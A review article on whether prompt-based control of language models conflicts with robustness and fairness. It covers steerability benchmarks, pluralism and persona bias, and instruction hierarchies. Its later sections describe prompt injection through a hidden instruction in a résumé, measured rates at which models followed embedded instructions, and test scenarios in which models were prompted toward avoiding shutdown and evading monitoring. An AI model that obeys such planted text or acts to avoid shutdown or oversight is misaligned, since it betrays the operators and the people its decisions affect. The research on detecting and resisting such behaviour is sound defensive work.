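# Controllability, Robustness and Fairness in Language Models Steered by Prompt: Do They Conflict?

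## What it means to control a model by prompt, and what could conflict

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on written dialogues, after which it usually follows written instructions, called prompts. The same trained model can serve as a school tutor in one product and a complaints desk in another, with only the prompt differing. Prompting is also the kind of control most people can exercise. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that users often lack the computing power to retrain a model or the access to edit its internals.

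A model that readily follows instructions might also follow an attacker's instructions. It might change its answer when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning, or treat people differently when a prompt mentions the group they belong to. The properties at stake are usually called controllability, robustness and fairness. It is hard to say in general whether they conflict, partly because robustness and fairness each cover several different properties.

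### One model, many products

Suppose an employer buys access to a model to help sort job applications. Its standing instructions tell the model to score each résumé from 0 to 100 against the requirements for a warehouse manager, give two sentences of reasons, and disregard age and family status. A recruiter then asks for the ten best of the morning's applicants, and software fetches the résumés and adds their text to the prompt. Nobody has retrained the model, and with different instructions it would answer staff questions about holiday pay.

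At least four parties have written something by this point. The provider trained the model and may have added rules. The employer, which builds a product on the model, is the deployer, and the recruiter is the user. The applicants have also written text, but nobody has given them a say in how the assistant works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts all this text into messages, each with a role that records its source and determines its authority.

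| Role | Written by | In the résumé assistant | Authority in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI's rules for the service | Highest of the messages |
| Developer | The deployer | The employer's scoring instructions | Below system |
| User | The person using the product | The recruiter's request | Below developer |
| Tool | A program | The fetched résumés | None of its own |
| Assistant | The model | Scores it has already given | None of its own |

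A few fixed rules in the document itself outrank all the messages. Quoted text has no authority of its own, wherever it appears. If a recruiter pastes a résumé into her message, the model should treat the résumé as material to assess and the sentence she types above it as a request. Such material gains authority only if a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI issued a new edition in October 2026, built around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

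Companies use different names for the sources of a model's instructions. OpenAI distinguishes system, developer and user, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes itself, operators and end users. Many openly available models have a single "system" role for all standing instructions, and "system prompt" has become the common term for whatever the provider or deployer sets in advance. A ranking of sources like OpenAI's is called an instruction hierarchy.

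The model receives the messages from all the roles as one sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the open models, explains that software joins the messages and adds special markers to show where each speaker begins or ends. For the résumé assistant, the sequence would be a marker for standing instructions, the employer's paragraph, a marker for the user's turn, the recruiter's request, the résumés, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues from there. If the software leaves out that last marker, some models continue the recruiter's message instead of answering it.

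The markers are a convention that a model learns in training. Two assistants that developers built from the same base model, Mistral 7B, use different markers, and each performs far worse with the wrong set. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that, in tests on several model families, changing only the role tag around the same content affected how readily models flagged errors. But a learned convention does not strictly separate one part of the prompt from another. David C explains this by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Engineers can build a database query so that the database never executes a customer's data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it handles every part of the prompt in the same way, as text from which to predict the next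 piece.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts as a supply chain in which each party adds a layer and generally sees only its own. The employer may not know what the provider inserted, the recruiter may not know what the employer wrote, and the applicants know nothing of either. When a score looks wrong, there may be no one who can read the whole text that produced it.

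### Controllability

Controllability is how reliably a model does what a party entitled to instruct it asks. If a job applicant hides a line in a résumé telling the employer's assistant to approve it, and the assistant does, the model has followed an instruction but the employer has lost control of it. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, calls control by an entitled party authorised steerability and control by anyone else unauthorised steerability. Informal discussions of "steerable" models often fail to distinguish the two.

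Researchers measure controllability as steerability, but they use that term for more than one thing. Miehling and colleagues measure how far a prompt can move a model's behaviour from its default. Others measure accuracy. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grades each output on whether it expresses the requested trait, and separately on whether it still answers the question and reads fluently. If an employer asks for slightly stricter scoring and the model gives every applicant 5 out of 100, the model's behaviour has moved a long way, but the scores are of no use to him.

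Steering can also change the intended quality of a text and, with it, a quality the user didn't ask to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) examined requests to change how difficult a text is to read, with no mention of formality, and found that formality could shift as well. It calls such unrequested changes side effects. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had more trouble when a request required difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions. An employer who asks for rejection letters that are both plainer and more formal is making such a request.

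### Three kinds of robustness, two of fairness

Robustness is how well intended behaviour holds up under interference, which can take quite different forms. One is hostile text, such as the hidden line in the résumé, which David C gives as an example of the danger. A robust assistant still gives that applicant the score their qualifications deserve.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output caused by irrelevant rewording, without any adversary. If the employer replaces "score" with "rate", or turns a paragraph of job requirements into a list, the ranking of applicants should stay the same. Miehling and colleagues mention this sensitivity as a problem for anyone who gives language models questionnaires designed for humans, since a word choice that a person would overlook can shift the answers unpredictably.

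An assistant that ignores every hidden line could still fail when the context changes. The employer may have tested its instructions on warehouse jobs and now use them for nursing posts, or the assistant may have reached the fortieth résumé in a long session. Even the position of a fact in the prompt is part of the context. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and got different descriptions of people and different rankings in decisions about resources.

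Fairness in the sense of equal treatment concerns the groups that a model describes or decides about. Two résumés that differ only in names suggesting different ethnic origins should get the same score, a comparison also used in hiring experiments. Neumann and colleagues distinguish allocative bias, where one group gets less of something, such as places on the shortlist, from representational bias, where the model stereotypes a group. The two-sentence reasons could show representational bias even if the scores were equal.

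The other sense of fairness is equal ability to represent different viewpoints. Say the employer asks the assistant to comment on a draft job advertisement as a trade-union representative would, and then as a shareholder would. If its shareholder is convincing but its union representative is a caricature, the assistant is unfair in this sense, even though it has made no decision about anyone. Miehling and colleagues have this sense in mind when they argue that models should be able to reflect a wide range of values and cultures. It requires nearly the opposite of equal treatment, because an assistant that disregarded every mention of identity would score the two résumés alike but could not comment as the union representative at all.

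### Five questions in place of one

Asking whether controllability conflicts with the rest therefore means asking about five pairs, and there is no reason to expect one answer.

Controllability can conflict with robustness to hostile text because the employer's instruction and the applicant's hidden line both rely on the model's ability to act on written requests. A model that cannot tell the two sources apart will become more or less obedient to both together. If it can tell them apart, it could become more obedient to the employer without becoming more obedient to the applicant. Whether controllability and robustness conflict therefore depends on how well training can teach that distinction.

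By contrast, accurate control and robustness to rewording should rise together, because an employer who reliably gets the ranking it asked for must get it under either phrasing. They would diverge only in a model that is steerable because it reacts strongly to small differences in text. Carrying instructions into a new context can help or hurt. The employer wants the model to still follow its instructions at the fortieth résumé, but a rule about lifting heavy boxes would exclude people for no reason if the model applied it to an office job.

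Equal treatment depends on what the person in control wants. An employer can tell a hiring assistant to disregard age or to look for a young team, and a more controllable model will follow either instruction better. Cases are harder when the employer mentions no group, but an instruction about something else affects one as a side effect. Representing different viewpoints requires control, because a model that no prompt can move represents only its default. An evaluation should check whether prompts move the model as easily towards one viewpoint as towards another.

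### What would count as a trade-off

Some loss is unavoidable at the extremes. An assistant that gives every résumé a score of 50 is immune to hostile text and treats all groups alike, but no employer would want it. To be useful, a claim that these goals conflict must be about models that somebody might choose to use, and it needs a way to compare them. Three imaginary models, tested on the résumé task, can serve as an example.

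| Model | Employer's instructions carried out | Hostile résumés that fail to change the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

Model C is worse than B in both columns, so there is no reason to pick it. A and B are each better than the other in one column. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. An employer that takes applications from the public would probably want B. A looks better if the tool only processes files written by the employer's own personnel department.

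Model C is mediocre at both tasks, but that doesn't show that the tasks conflict, because moving from C to B improves both. A trade-off is a real limit when no available model does better on both goals than the models on the frontier, and this can change as new models are released. If a provider released a fourth model that scored 92% and 85%, it would beat all three, and the choice between A and B would no longer matter. Claiming that no possible model could do this requires an argument about how such models work, not just a table of results.

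Two other patterns can look like a limit. One is a loss caused by a particular method. Suppose a provider trains its model to resist hidden lines by penalising it whenever it acts on an instruction inside a document, and the model also becomes less attentive to the employer. Until someone has tried the alternatives, that loss can be attributed only to this way of training. Methods of steering differ too, and which one gives the best trade-off depends on the task. Xu and colleagues compared prompting with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal numerical states. One of their tests required Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to express a personality trait through an exact piece of wording. The best activation method scored 2.34 out of 4 for the trait and only 2.12 once the grade also included relevance and fluency, which looks as if control reduced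 quality. Prompting with three worked examples scored 3.18 and 3.47 on the same measures. In a looser version of the task, which fixed the manner of expression but not the words, the activation method scored higher on both measures, with 3.63 and 3.48 against 2.94 and 3.27 for prompting.

The other pattern is a correlation across models that differ in many respects. Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring. A short instruction at the end of the prompt either encouraged such behaviour or forbade it. The two versions without assistant training misbehaved in 24% and 25% of their usable answers under the prohibition, and in 66% and 60% under encouragement. The four trained versions misbehaved in 3% to 10% of answers under the prohibition and in 72% to 82% under encouragement. Plotted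 together, these results would suggest that models that are easier to restrain are also easier to push into misbehaving.

But the two groups differ in everything that assistant training adds. Within the trained group the pattern does not hold. The smaller "Instruct" version did better than the smaller "Thinking" version on both counts, with 4% against 10% under the prohibition and 72% against 82% under encouragement. Those gaps amount to a handful of scenarios, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points, so they hardly establish the reverse pattern. A more basic limitation is that the experiment could not show whether a model is able to obey an operator and refuse an intruder, because both instructions appeared in the same place in the prompt with nothing to mark whose they were.

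## Measuring how far a prompt moves a model, and whether it moves equally in every direction

Researchers have to measure steerability before they can test whether it reduces robustness or fairness. Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research built a benchmark for steering by prompt alone. It records how a model describes itself by default, adds statements of principle to the system prompt, and measures how far the description shifts in each of two opposite directions.

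### From yes-or-no answers to an index

The benchmark uses short first-person statements from a public Anthropic dataset. Each statement belongs to a dimension, such as agreeableness or political conservatism, and expresses its positive or negative end. For agreeableness, "It is important to be kind" is positive and "I am cold and aloof" is negative. Miehling and colleagues kept 32 dimensions with at least 300 clearly labelled statements at each end. For each end, they set aside 100 statements for steering and 200 for questioning the model.

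To establish a baseline, the evaluation first gives the model statements, each with the question of whether it would say such a thing, and compares the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". A yes to a positive statement or a no to a negative one counts towards the positive end, and the other answers count towards the negative end. Each answer adds 2(*c* − 0.5) to its total, where *c* is the confidence in the statement's label, so statements with clearer labels count for more. A confidence of 0.95 adds 0.9, and 0.5 adds nothing. The two totals define a beta distribution, a curve over the scale from 0 to 1. Its average shows where the model stands, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

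For the second step, the system prompt tells the model that it abides by certain principles and lists *k* statements from one end of the dimension. The model then answers questions as before, which gives a steered profile. The steerability index for the positive direction is

$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

Here *p* is the baseline profile and *p*ₖ⁺ is the profile after *k* positive statements. The two profiles with hats are the extremes a model would reach if all its answers fell at one end. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. The numerator is the distance to the positive end before steering minus the distance after, so it is negative if the model has moved away from that end.

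For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, had an average baseline score of 0.584 for political conservatism. If the extremes lie at roughly 0 and 1, the distances reduce to differences between averages, and the model starts 0.416 from the conservative end. If one conservative statement in the prompt raised its average to 0.784, the remaining distance would be 0.216, and the index would be (0.416 − 0.216) / 1 = 0.20.

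The same model's baseline for political liberalism was 0.990, so its index in that direction could not exceed about 0.01, however closely it followed a liberal prompt. Its index in the other direction could reach 0.99. All six models in the study had similar baselines, at least 0.92 for liberalism and between 0.50 and 0.67 for conservatism. They were small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, and AI has advanced a lot since, so these figures may not apply to current models.

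Miehling and colleagues found that the models were generally easier to steer in the negative direction than in the positive one. After a single statement, Llama 3 8B's average index was 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. Much of that asymmetry comes from the model's starting point. Its baselines average about 0.75 over the 32 dimensions, which leaves a quarter of the scale above and three quarters below, so it moved most of the available distance in both directions. For IBM's Granite 7B, the indices were 0.05 and 0.16 from an average baseline of 0.68. It therefore moved about 15% of the available distance upwards and 24% downwards, so some resistance seems to remain after allowing for the starting point. These calculations are rough, because the published averages cover only some groups of dimensions. Because the formula divides by the whole scale, a low index can mean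 either that a model resists steering or that its baseline was already close to the end of the scale.

Plotting the index against the number of statements gives a steerability curve. More statements usually moved a model further, and the curves of more advanced models rose higher and flattened sooner, perhaps because fewer statements were enough to steer them. However, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved less when the prompt contained more statements. Miehling and colleagues suggest that this may be due to a defence against attacks that fill a prompt with many examples, which their long lists of statements resemble. If so, making the model robust to hostile text also made it less controllable, but they did not test this.

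### Coverage, overshooting and side effects

An index for one dimension cannot show side effects, such as a text becoming more formal when the user only asked for it to be harder to read. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* therefore uses fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treats the four scores as the coordinates of a point. The user's request defines a target point, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between that target and the model's output.

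Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 with everything else unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. It has overshot the requested change of 0.3 by 0.1, which is a miscalibration of 0.33. It has also moved the text by 0.4 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, a total distance of 0.5. The change in formality is at right angles to the request, so the score for side effects is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The steering error is about 0.32, but the user could not tell from that figure alone whether the overshoot or the side effect was worse.

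A test built from real conversations can also miss failures on unusual requests, since people often ask for a text to be longer and more formal but rarely for it to be shorter and more formal. The study gave equal weight to 2,048 goals, 32 for each of 64 source texts. The results were similar whether or not the source texts were spread evenly over the space, so the failures were probably not concentrated in one overrepresented region.

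Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at moving the requested distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and the best score in the family was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. That model's steering error was 0.535 when the request was to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, against 0.404 when both moved the same way.

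More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left severe side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best helped more. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, below the 0.429 that OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1 reached in one attempt. Small models can evidently produce the right text, but they seldom do so on the first try.

Further training made good attempts more common. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for low steering error cut its average error from 0.300 to 0.119 and its miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294. Side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160, but the untrained model's figure was low partly because it returned the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects.

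When the reward counted only accurate movement in the requested direction, side effects rose to 0.366, and when it counted only side effects, miscalibration rose to 1.463. Rewarding the combined error led to less miscalibration and smaller side effects than rewarding accurate movement alone. A developer who trained only for accuracy could easily have mistaken the resulting side effects for an unavoidable consequence of control.

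### Narrower instructions and numerical ones

Xu and colleagues examined how control changes as instructions become more specific. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers three domains: personality, sentiment and features of language. Each domain has three levels of specificity, with eight targets per level. At the first level, a model might have to express autonomy. At the second, it has to do so through choices the speaker makes, and at the third, it has to include the word "self-authored". Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, grades each response on how well it meets the target, its relevance and its fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so one bad grade lowers it sharply.

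Prompts remained effective as the instructions narrowed. Averaged over the three domains, Gemma 2 9B's combined score with a plain instruction was 2.96 at the first level, 3.21 at the second and 3.12 at the third. The best activation method's score fell from 3.02 at the first level to 1.92 at the third. The first few worked examples in the prompt brought most of the benefit, much like the flattening curves reported by Miehling and colleagues. At the third level, adding more examples helped less and sometimes did harm.

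All three models in that study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each test involved one instruction in one exchange. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends such tests to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. It scores control together with how much reasoning ability and safety a model retains.

Words like "slightly" don't specify how far a model should go. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers instead. It represents a user's preference as a list of weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, and software places the list in front of the prompt. Reward models, which learn from human choices to score answers, score each quality separately. Training aims to raise the weighted sum of the scores and penalises the model if the scores stray too far from the proportions in the list. At each step, the method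 recalculates how much each aim should count, to try to find a change that serves both.

He and colleagues trained a single model on eleven weightings of humour against helpfulness, from no humour to only humour, and did the same for harmlessness against helpfulness. For both pairs, a higher weight on a quality always brought relatively more of it, giving a rank correlation of 1.00. An earlier method that trains a model to read target scores in its prompt averaged 0.85. Training a separate model for each of five weightings also achieved 1.00, but He and colleagues' method needs only one model and produces better results. For humour and helpfulness, they measured the range of score combinations that each method could match or beat, and theirs reached 14.2 against 6.8 for the separate models. The difference was small for harmlessness and helpfulness, at 10.2 against 9.0.

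Their main comparison does not include plain prompting, such as asking an ordinary assistant to be fairly funny, so it is unclear how much the numbers add to a well-written sentence. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) also omit plain prompting in *Conditioned Language Policy*, because they trained their prompting baseline on the weights. In their tests on summaries, mostly with a very small model, adjusting the model's parameters to the weights gave a wider range of trade-offs than writing the weights into the prompt. He and colleagues got a wide range by writing the weights into the prompt, so the narrower range that Wang and colleagues got from prompting may have come from the training.

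According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the standard goal in training such models is the best average result over all preferences. But an average can be high even if the model serves an uncommon preference badly. If the preferences are viewpoints rather than degrees of humour, this is a fairness problem.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a town council wants to use a model to explore whether to close the main street to cars. Among residents, 60% support the closure, 30% oppose it and 10% want a trial first. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways the model could fairly reflect this disagreement.

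Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable, the model would set out all three positions in one answer. Under steerable pluralism, it would answer from a perspective the council asks for, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on passing traffic. Under distributional pluralism, it would give one resident's opinion each time, so that over many runs it supports the closure in 60% of its answers, opposes it in 30% and suggests a trial in 10%.

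Each kind of pluralism requires someone to make a contestable choice. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which opinions are reasonable, and a model that lists a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. For steerable pluralism, the provider must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as "shopkeeper" encourage stereotypes. For distributional pluralism, someone must choose a population for the model to imitate, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as that population holds it.

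Prompts most directly serve steerable pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that steerable pluralism requires an answer to be faithful to the requested perspective, and that a changed answer does not establish this. A caricature of the shopkeeper could get a high steerability index, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study caricature.

A model can also succeed at one kind of pluralism and fail at another. A model that gives the same convincing speech whenever it plays a shopkeeper is steerable, but it misses the shopkeepers who support the closure. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training, which teaches models to give answers that people prefer, can reduce distributional pluralism. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) confirms this loss and finds that such training can also make models worse at adapting to a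 distribution of answers that the prompt indicates. Its further training method improves both, so these losses are not inherent in assistant training. Progress on Overton pluralism includes *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one small model to offer several perspectives, a task for which an earlier system combined several models.

### Whose views are harder to elicit

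*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced a test for this that later studies have reused. Its dataset, OpinionQA, uses multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to compare a model's distribution of answers with those of demographic groups. The model first answers without context, which gives its default opinions, and then with information about the group it should represent. Sorensen and colleagues cite the study among their evidence that many models leaned towards the views of liberal and wealthy Americans, and as a sign that steering a model towards a particular group was far from solved.

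Multiple-choice answers may not show how a model writes in someone's voice. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had seven models write statements as a person with a given identity and opinion. Some combinations were typical, such as a liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and others were unusual, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

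On average, the models expressed the requested opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for unusual combinations than for typical ones. The difference was largest in politics, at 75.9% for unusual combinations and 92.5% for typical ones. Sometimes a model wrote the group's stereotypical opinion even though the prompt had asked for the opposite. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative have such mixed views, holding at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

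A model's default opinion did little to predict which opinions it could express. In only 51.5% of cases, hardly better than chance, the models were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen in the multiple-choice survey. Miehling and colleagues had concluded that baselines matter a great deal for steering, but they asked yes-or-no questions before and after steering. A baseline may limit how far such answers can move without limiting what a model can write on request.

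Some of the unevenness could come from the reward models that providers use in training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to the OpinionQA questions, then turned the scores into distributions of opinion. The models varied in how closely they matched people's views overall, but much less in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. This differs from the lean that Sorensen and colleagues describe in language models, so we can't assume that the same groups benefit at every stage.

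Elle also added demographic descriptions to the prompts, in three forms, to steer the reward models towards particular groups. This had little effect, and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the description. The data come mainly from the third quarter of 2024, and Elle did not train language models with these reward models. Still, the finding matters for methods like that of He and colleagues, which use a reward model to measure success. If its scores match some groups' idea of a helpful answer better than others', changing the weight on helpfulness won't correct that bias.

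### Whether raising steerability narrows the differences

Liu and colleagues tested one family of models, Tulu 2, in two sizes and after two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then trains it further on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Their results, averaged over politics, race and gender, show how often each version expressed the requested opinion.

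| Tulu 2 version | Typical combinations | Unusual combinations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised | 82.8% | 68.1% | 14.7 |
| 7B, with DPO | 88.8% | 73.7% | 15.1 |
| 70B, supervised | 81.1% | 74.4% | 6.6 |
| 70B, with DPO | 86.1% | 80.0% | 6.1 |

DPO made both sizes of model more steerable towards typical and unusual combinations of views, but the gap between the two stayed almost the same. The gap was less than half as large in the larger models, although they were slightly less steerable towards typical combinations. Higher average steerability therefore does not by itself indicate more equal steerability, since the two can change independently.

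Training on human feedback had less even effects. Liu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuned models with versions of Llama 2 trained with a reward model based on human judgements. Average steerability was 81.1% for the first group and 90.3% for the second, with larger gains for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. The second group's statements were also up to 58.2% less diverse. However, the models were trained on different data, so the type of training may not be the only cause.

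A difference between two kinds of request can also shrink because the model gets worse at the easier kind. In the text-rewriting experiment in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, some requests moved difficulty and formality together, and others moved them apart. Training reduced the difference in side effects between the two kinds from 0.114 to 0.005. But the side-effect score, where lower is better, improved only from 0.330 to 0.317 for the harder requests, while it worsened from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier ones. An evaluation of viewpoints should therefore report how well a model represents each viewpoint, as well as the differences between them.

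Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured unevenness in more detail by comparing pairs of prompts that differed in one stated attribute, such as high or low risk tolerance. They recorded how much the odds of choosing one answer over another changed. Their main tests covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of open models, with each pair made up of a model before and after assistant training. Training multiplied the average effect of an attribute by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model pair. In OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

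Such patterns were hard to transfer from one model to another. Zhou and colleagues tried 42 transfers, and even with a flexible method, none predicted the new model's responses significantly better than multiplying all its effects by the same number. Developers will therefore have to measure each new model to learn which attributes it underplays.

They also checked whether models that respond more strongly to personas resemble real people more closely. In six of eight comparisons with OpinionQA survey data, the more responsive version of a model fitted the human answers worse. That version had always had more training, so the worse fit could be due to other effects of training. Most of the gap in fit came from exaggeration. Adjusting a single number per model, which makes all its answer probabilities more or less extreme, almost closed the gap between the two versions.

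That adjustment cannot correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups, for example by making older people more likely than younger people to agree with a statement when surveys show the opposite. In a separate test, the models got the direction of such differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Training significantly changed this accuracy only in Llama 3.1, where it improved.

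## Hostile instructions and the question of who may steer

The simplest argument that controllability conflicts with robustness to hostile text is that a model that gets better at following its operator's instructions may also get better at following a stranger's. In prompt injection, the hostile text arrives inside something the model has to process, such as a web page or a résumé. David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that it may never be possible to stop such attacks completely, because models do not strictly separate instructions from other text.

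### Capable models obey intruders too

If the argument is right, models that follow instructions better should be more vulnerable. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found this pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which worked on passages that sometimes contained an instruction to do something else. The 1.7-billion-parameter model abandoned its task to follow that instruction in 26% of cases, the 4-billion model in 74% and the 32-billion model in 95%. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it could not carry out the instruction.

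Hoscilowicz tested models on 76 scenarios that invite misbehaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, and found that a few words in the prompt can greatly change how a capable model behaves. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 "Instruct" model misbehaved in 81.69% of its answers when the prompt encouraged this and in 2.82% when the prompt forbade it. Refusals rose only from 12.68% to 19.72%, so most of the drop in misbehaviour came from answers that did the task acceptably.

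Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers, and different wordings might have produced different rates. The prompts did not identify who gave each instruction, so the result shows that the model is highly steerable, but not that it would obey an intruder over its operator.

Hoscilowicz still draws a dilemma from it. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that a developer can reliably make a model stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorised steerability. The dilemma is sharpest for models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Researchers have proposed deleting dangerous knowledge from such models or making the weights hard to modify, but Hoscilowicz considers keeping the weights private the only widely used way to allow authorised steering while limiting unauthorised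 steering. Ranking the sources of instructions can't solve this problem, because whoever downloads a model also writes its system prompt.

### Ranking the sources

Where the provider does keep control of the model, there is a reply to the conflict argument: obedience can depend on who gave the instruction. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages into a rule. It starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. Each source narrows the set to the responses its instructions allow. If a source's instructions would leave the set empty, the model ignores them. In symbols,

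$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *B*₀ contains every response, *C*ᵢ contains the responses that source *i* allows, and *B*ᵢ is what remains after that source has had its turn.

Suppose the résumé assistant can vary only three things in its reply: a score from 0 to 100, the language (English or French), and the length of its reasons (one, two or three sentences). That gives 101 × 2 × 3 = 606 possible replies. The employer instructs it to give two sentences of reasons and a score that reflects the applicant's qualifications, which in this case is 55. That leaves two replies, one in each language. The recruiter asks for French, which leaves one. The résumé also contains a hidden instruction to give a score of 100, but the remaining reply does not satisfy it. The assistant ignores the hidden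 instruction and gives a score of 55, in French, with two sentences of reasons.

If the recruiter had asked for one sentence in French, her request as a whole would be incompatible with the employer's. Read literally, the formula would discard the request for French along with the one-sentence limit, so a model should treat them as separate instructions.

It also allows low-ranking instructions that contradict nothing. If the résumé contained an instruction to email a colleague, and the employer had never mentioned email, the instruction would be allowed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this by giving documents no authority of their own. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) also avoids it, by counting any action beyond what the higher-ranking sources authorised as a conflict. The paper adds that the same text can be data in one task and an instruction in another. A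 question about a product's release date in an email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox. If the user wants the assistant to answer the emails, the question becomes a request to disclose the date, which may conflict with a company rule against sharing project details.

### Training a model to respect the ranking

A model has to learn this rule from examples, and Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed their examples to avoid three problems. If a task is too hard, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to rank. If another model grades the answers, it may misjudge subtle conflicts. And a model rewarded for resisting bad instructions may learn to score well by refusing almost everything, which is called overrefusal.

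The tasks are therefore easy, and a short program marks the answers. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as an order to include the word "kiwi", and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. Some tasks combine two to six constraints. Others ask the model to find a pattern in a message and report it in a fixed format. A fourth group tests whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look forbidden, such as repeating a password marked as not confidential in its instructions.

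During training, a second model fills the blank with a message meant to make the first model break its instructions. It tests drafts on the current version of the first model and revises them within a fixed budget, so the messages become harder to resist as the first model improves. The first model then answers several times, the program grades the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing, to preserve the model's other abilities.

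They applied this to GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Its average robustness, meaning the share of replies that satisfy the highest-ranking constraint despite a conflicting message, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Some of the tests resembled the training tasks, but the model also improved on conversations in which people had tried to break earlier OpenAI models, where the conflicts were too subtle for a program to grade.

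In a harder test, 127 paid people tried to break the models. They could revise their attempts as often as they liked and shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained model. Having the model check each reply before release reduced their success rate to 7.1%. But when Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

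The result most relevant to the supposed conflict concerns safety instructions. With a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful as before. The same training made the model more responsive to high-ranking text and less responsive to low-ranking text, which shows that control and vulnerability are not a single property.

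### What the protection costs

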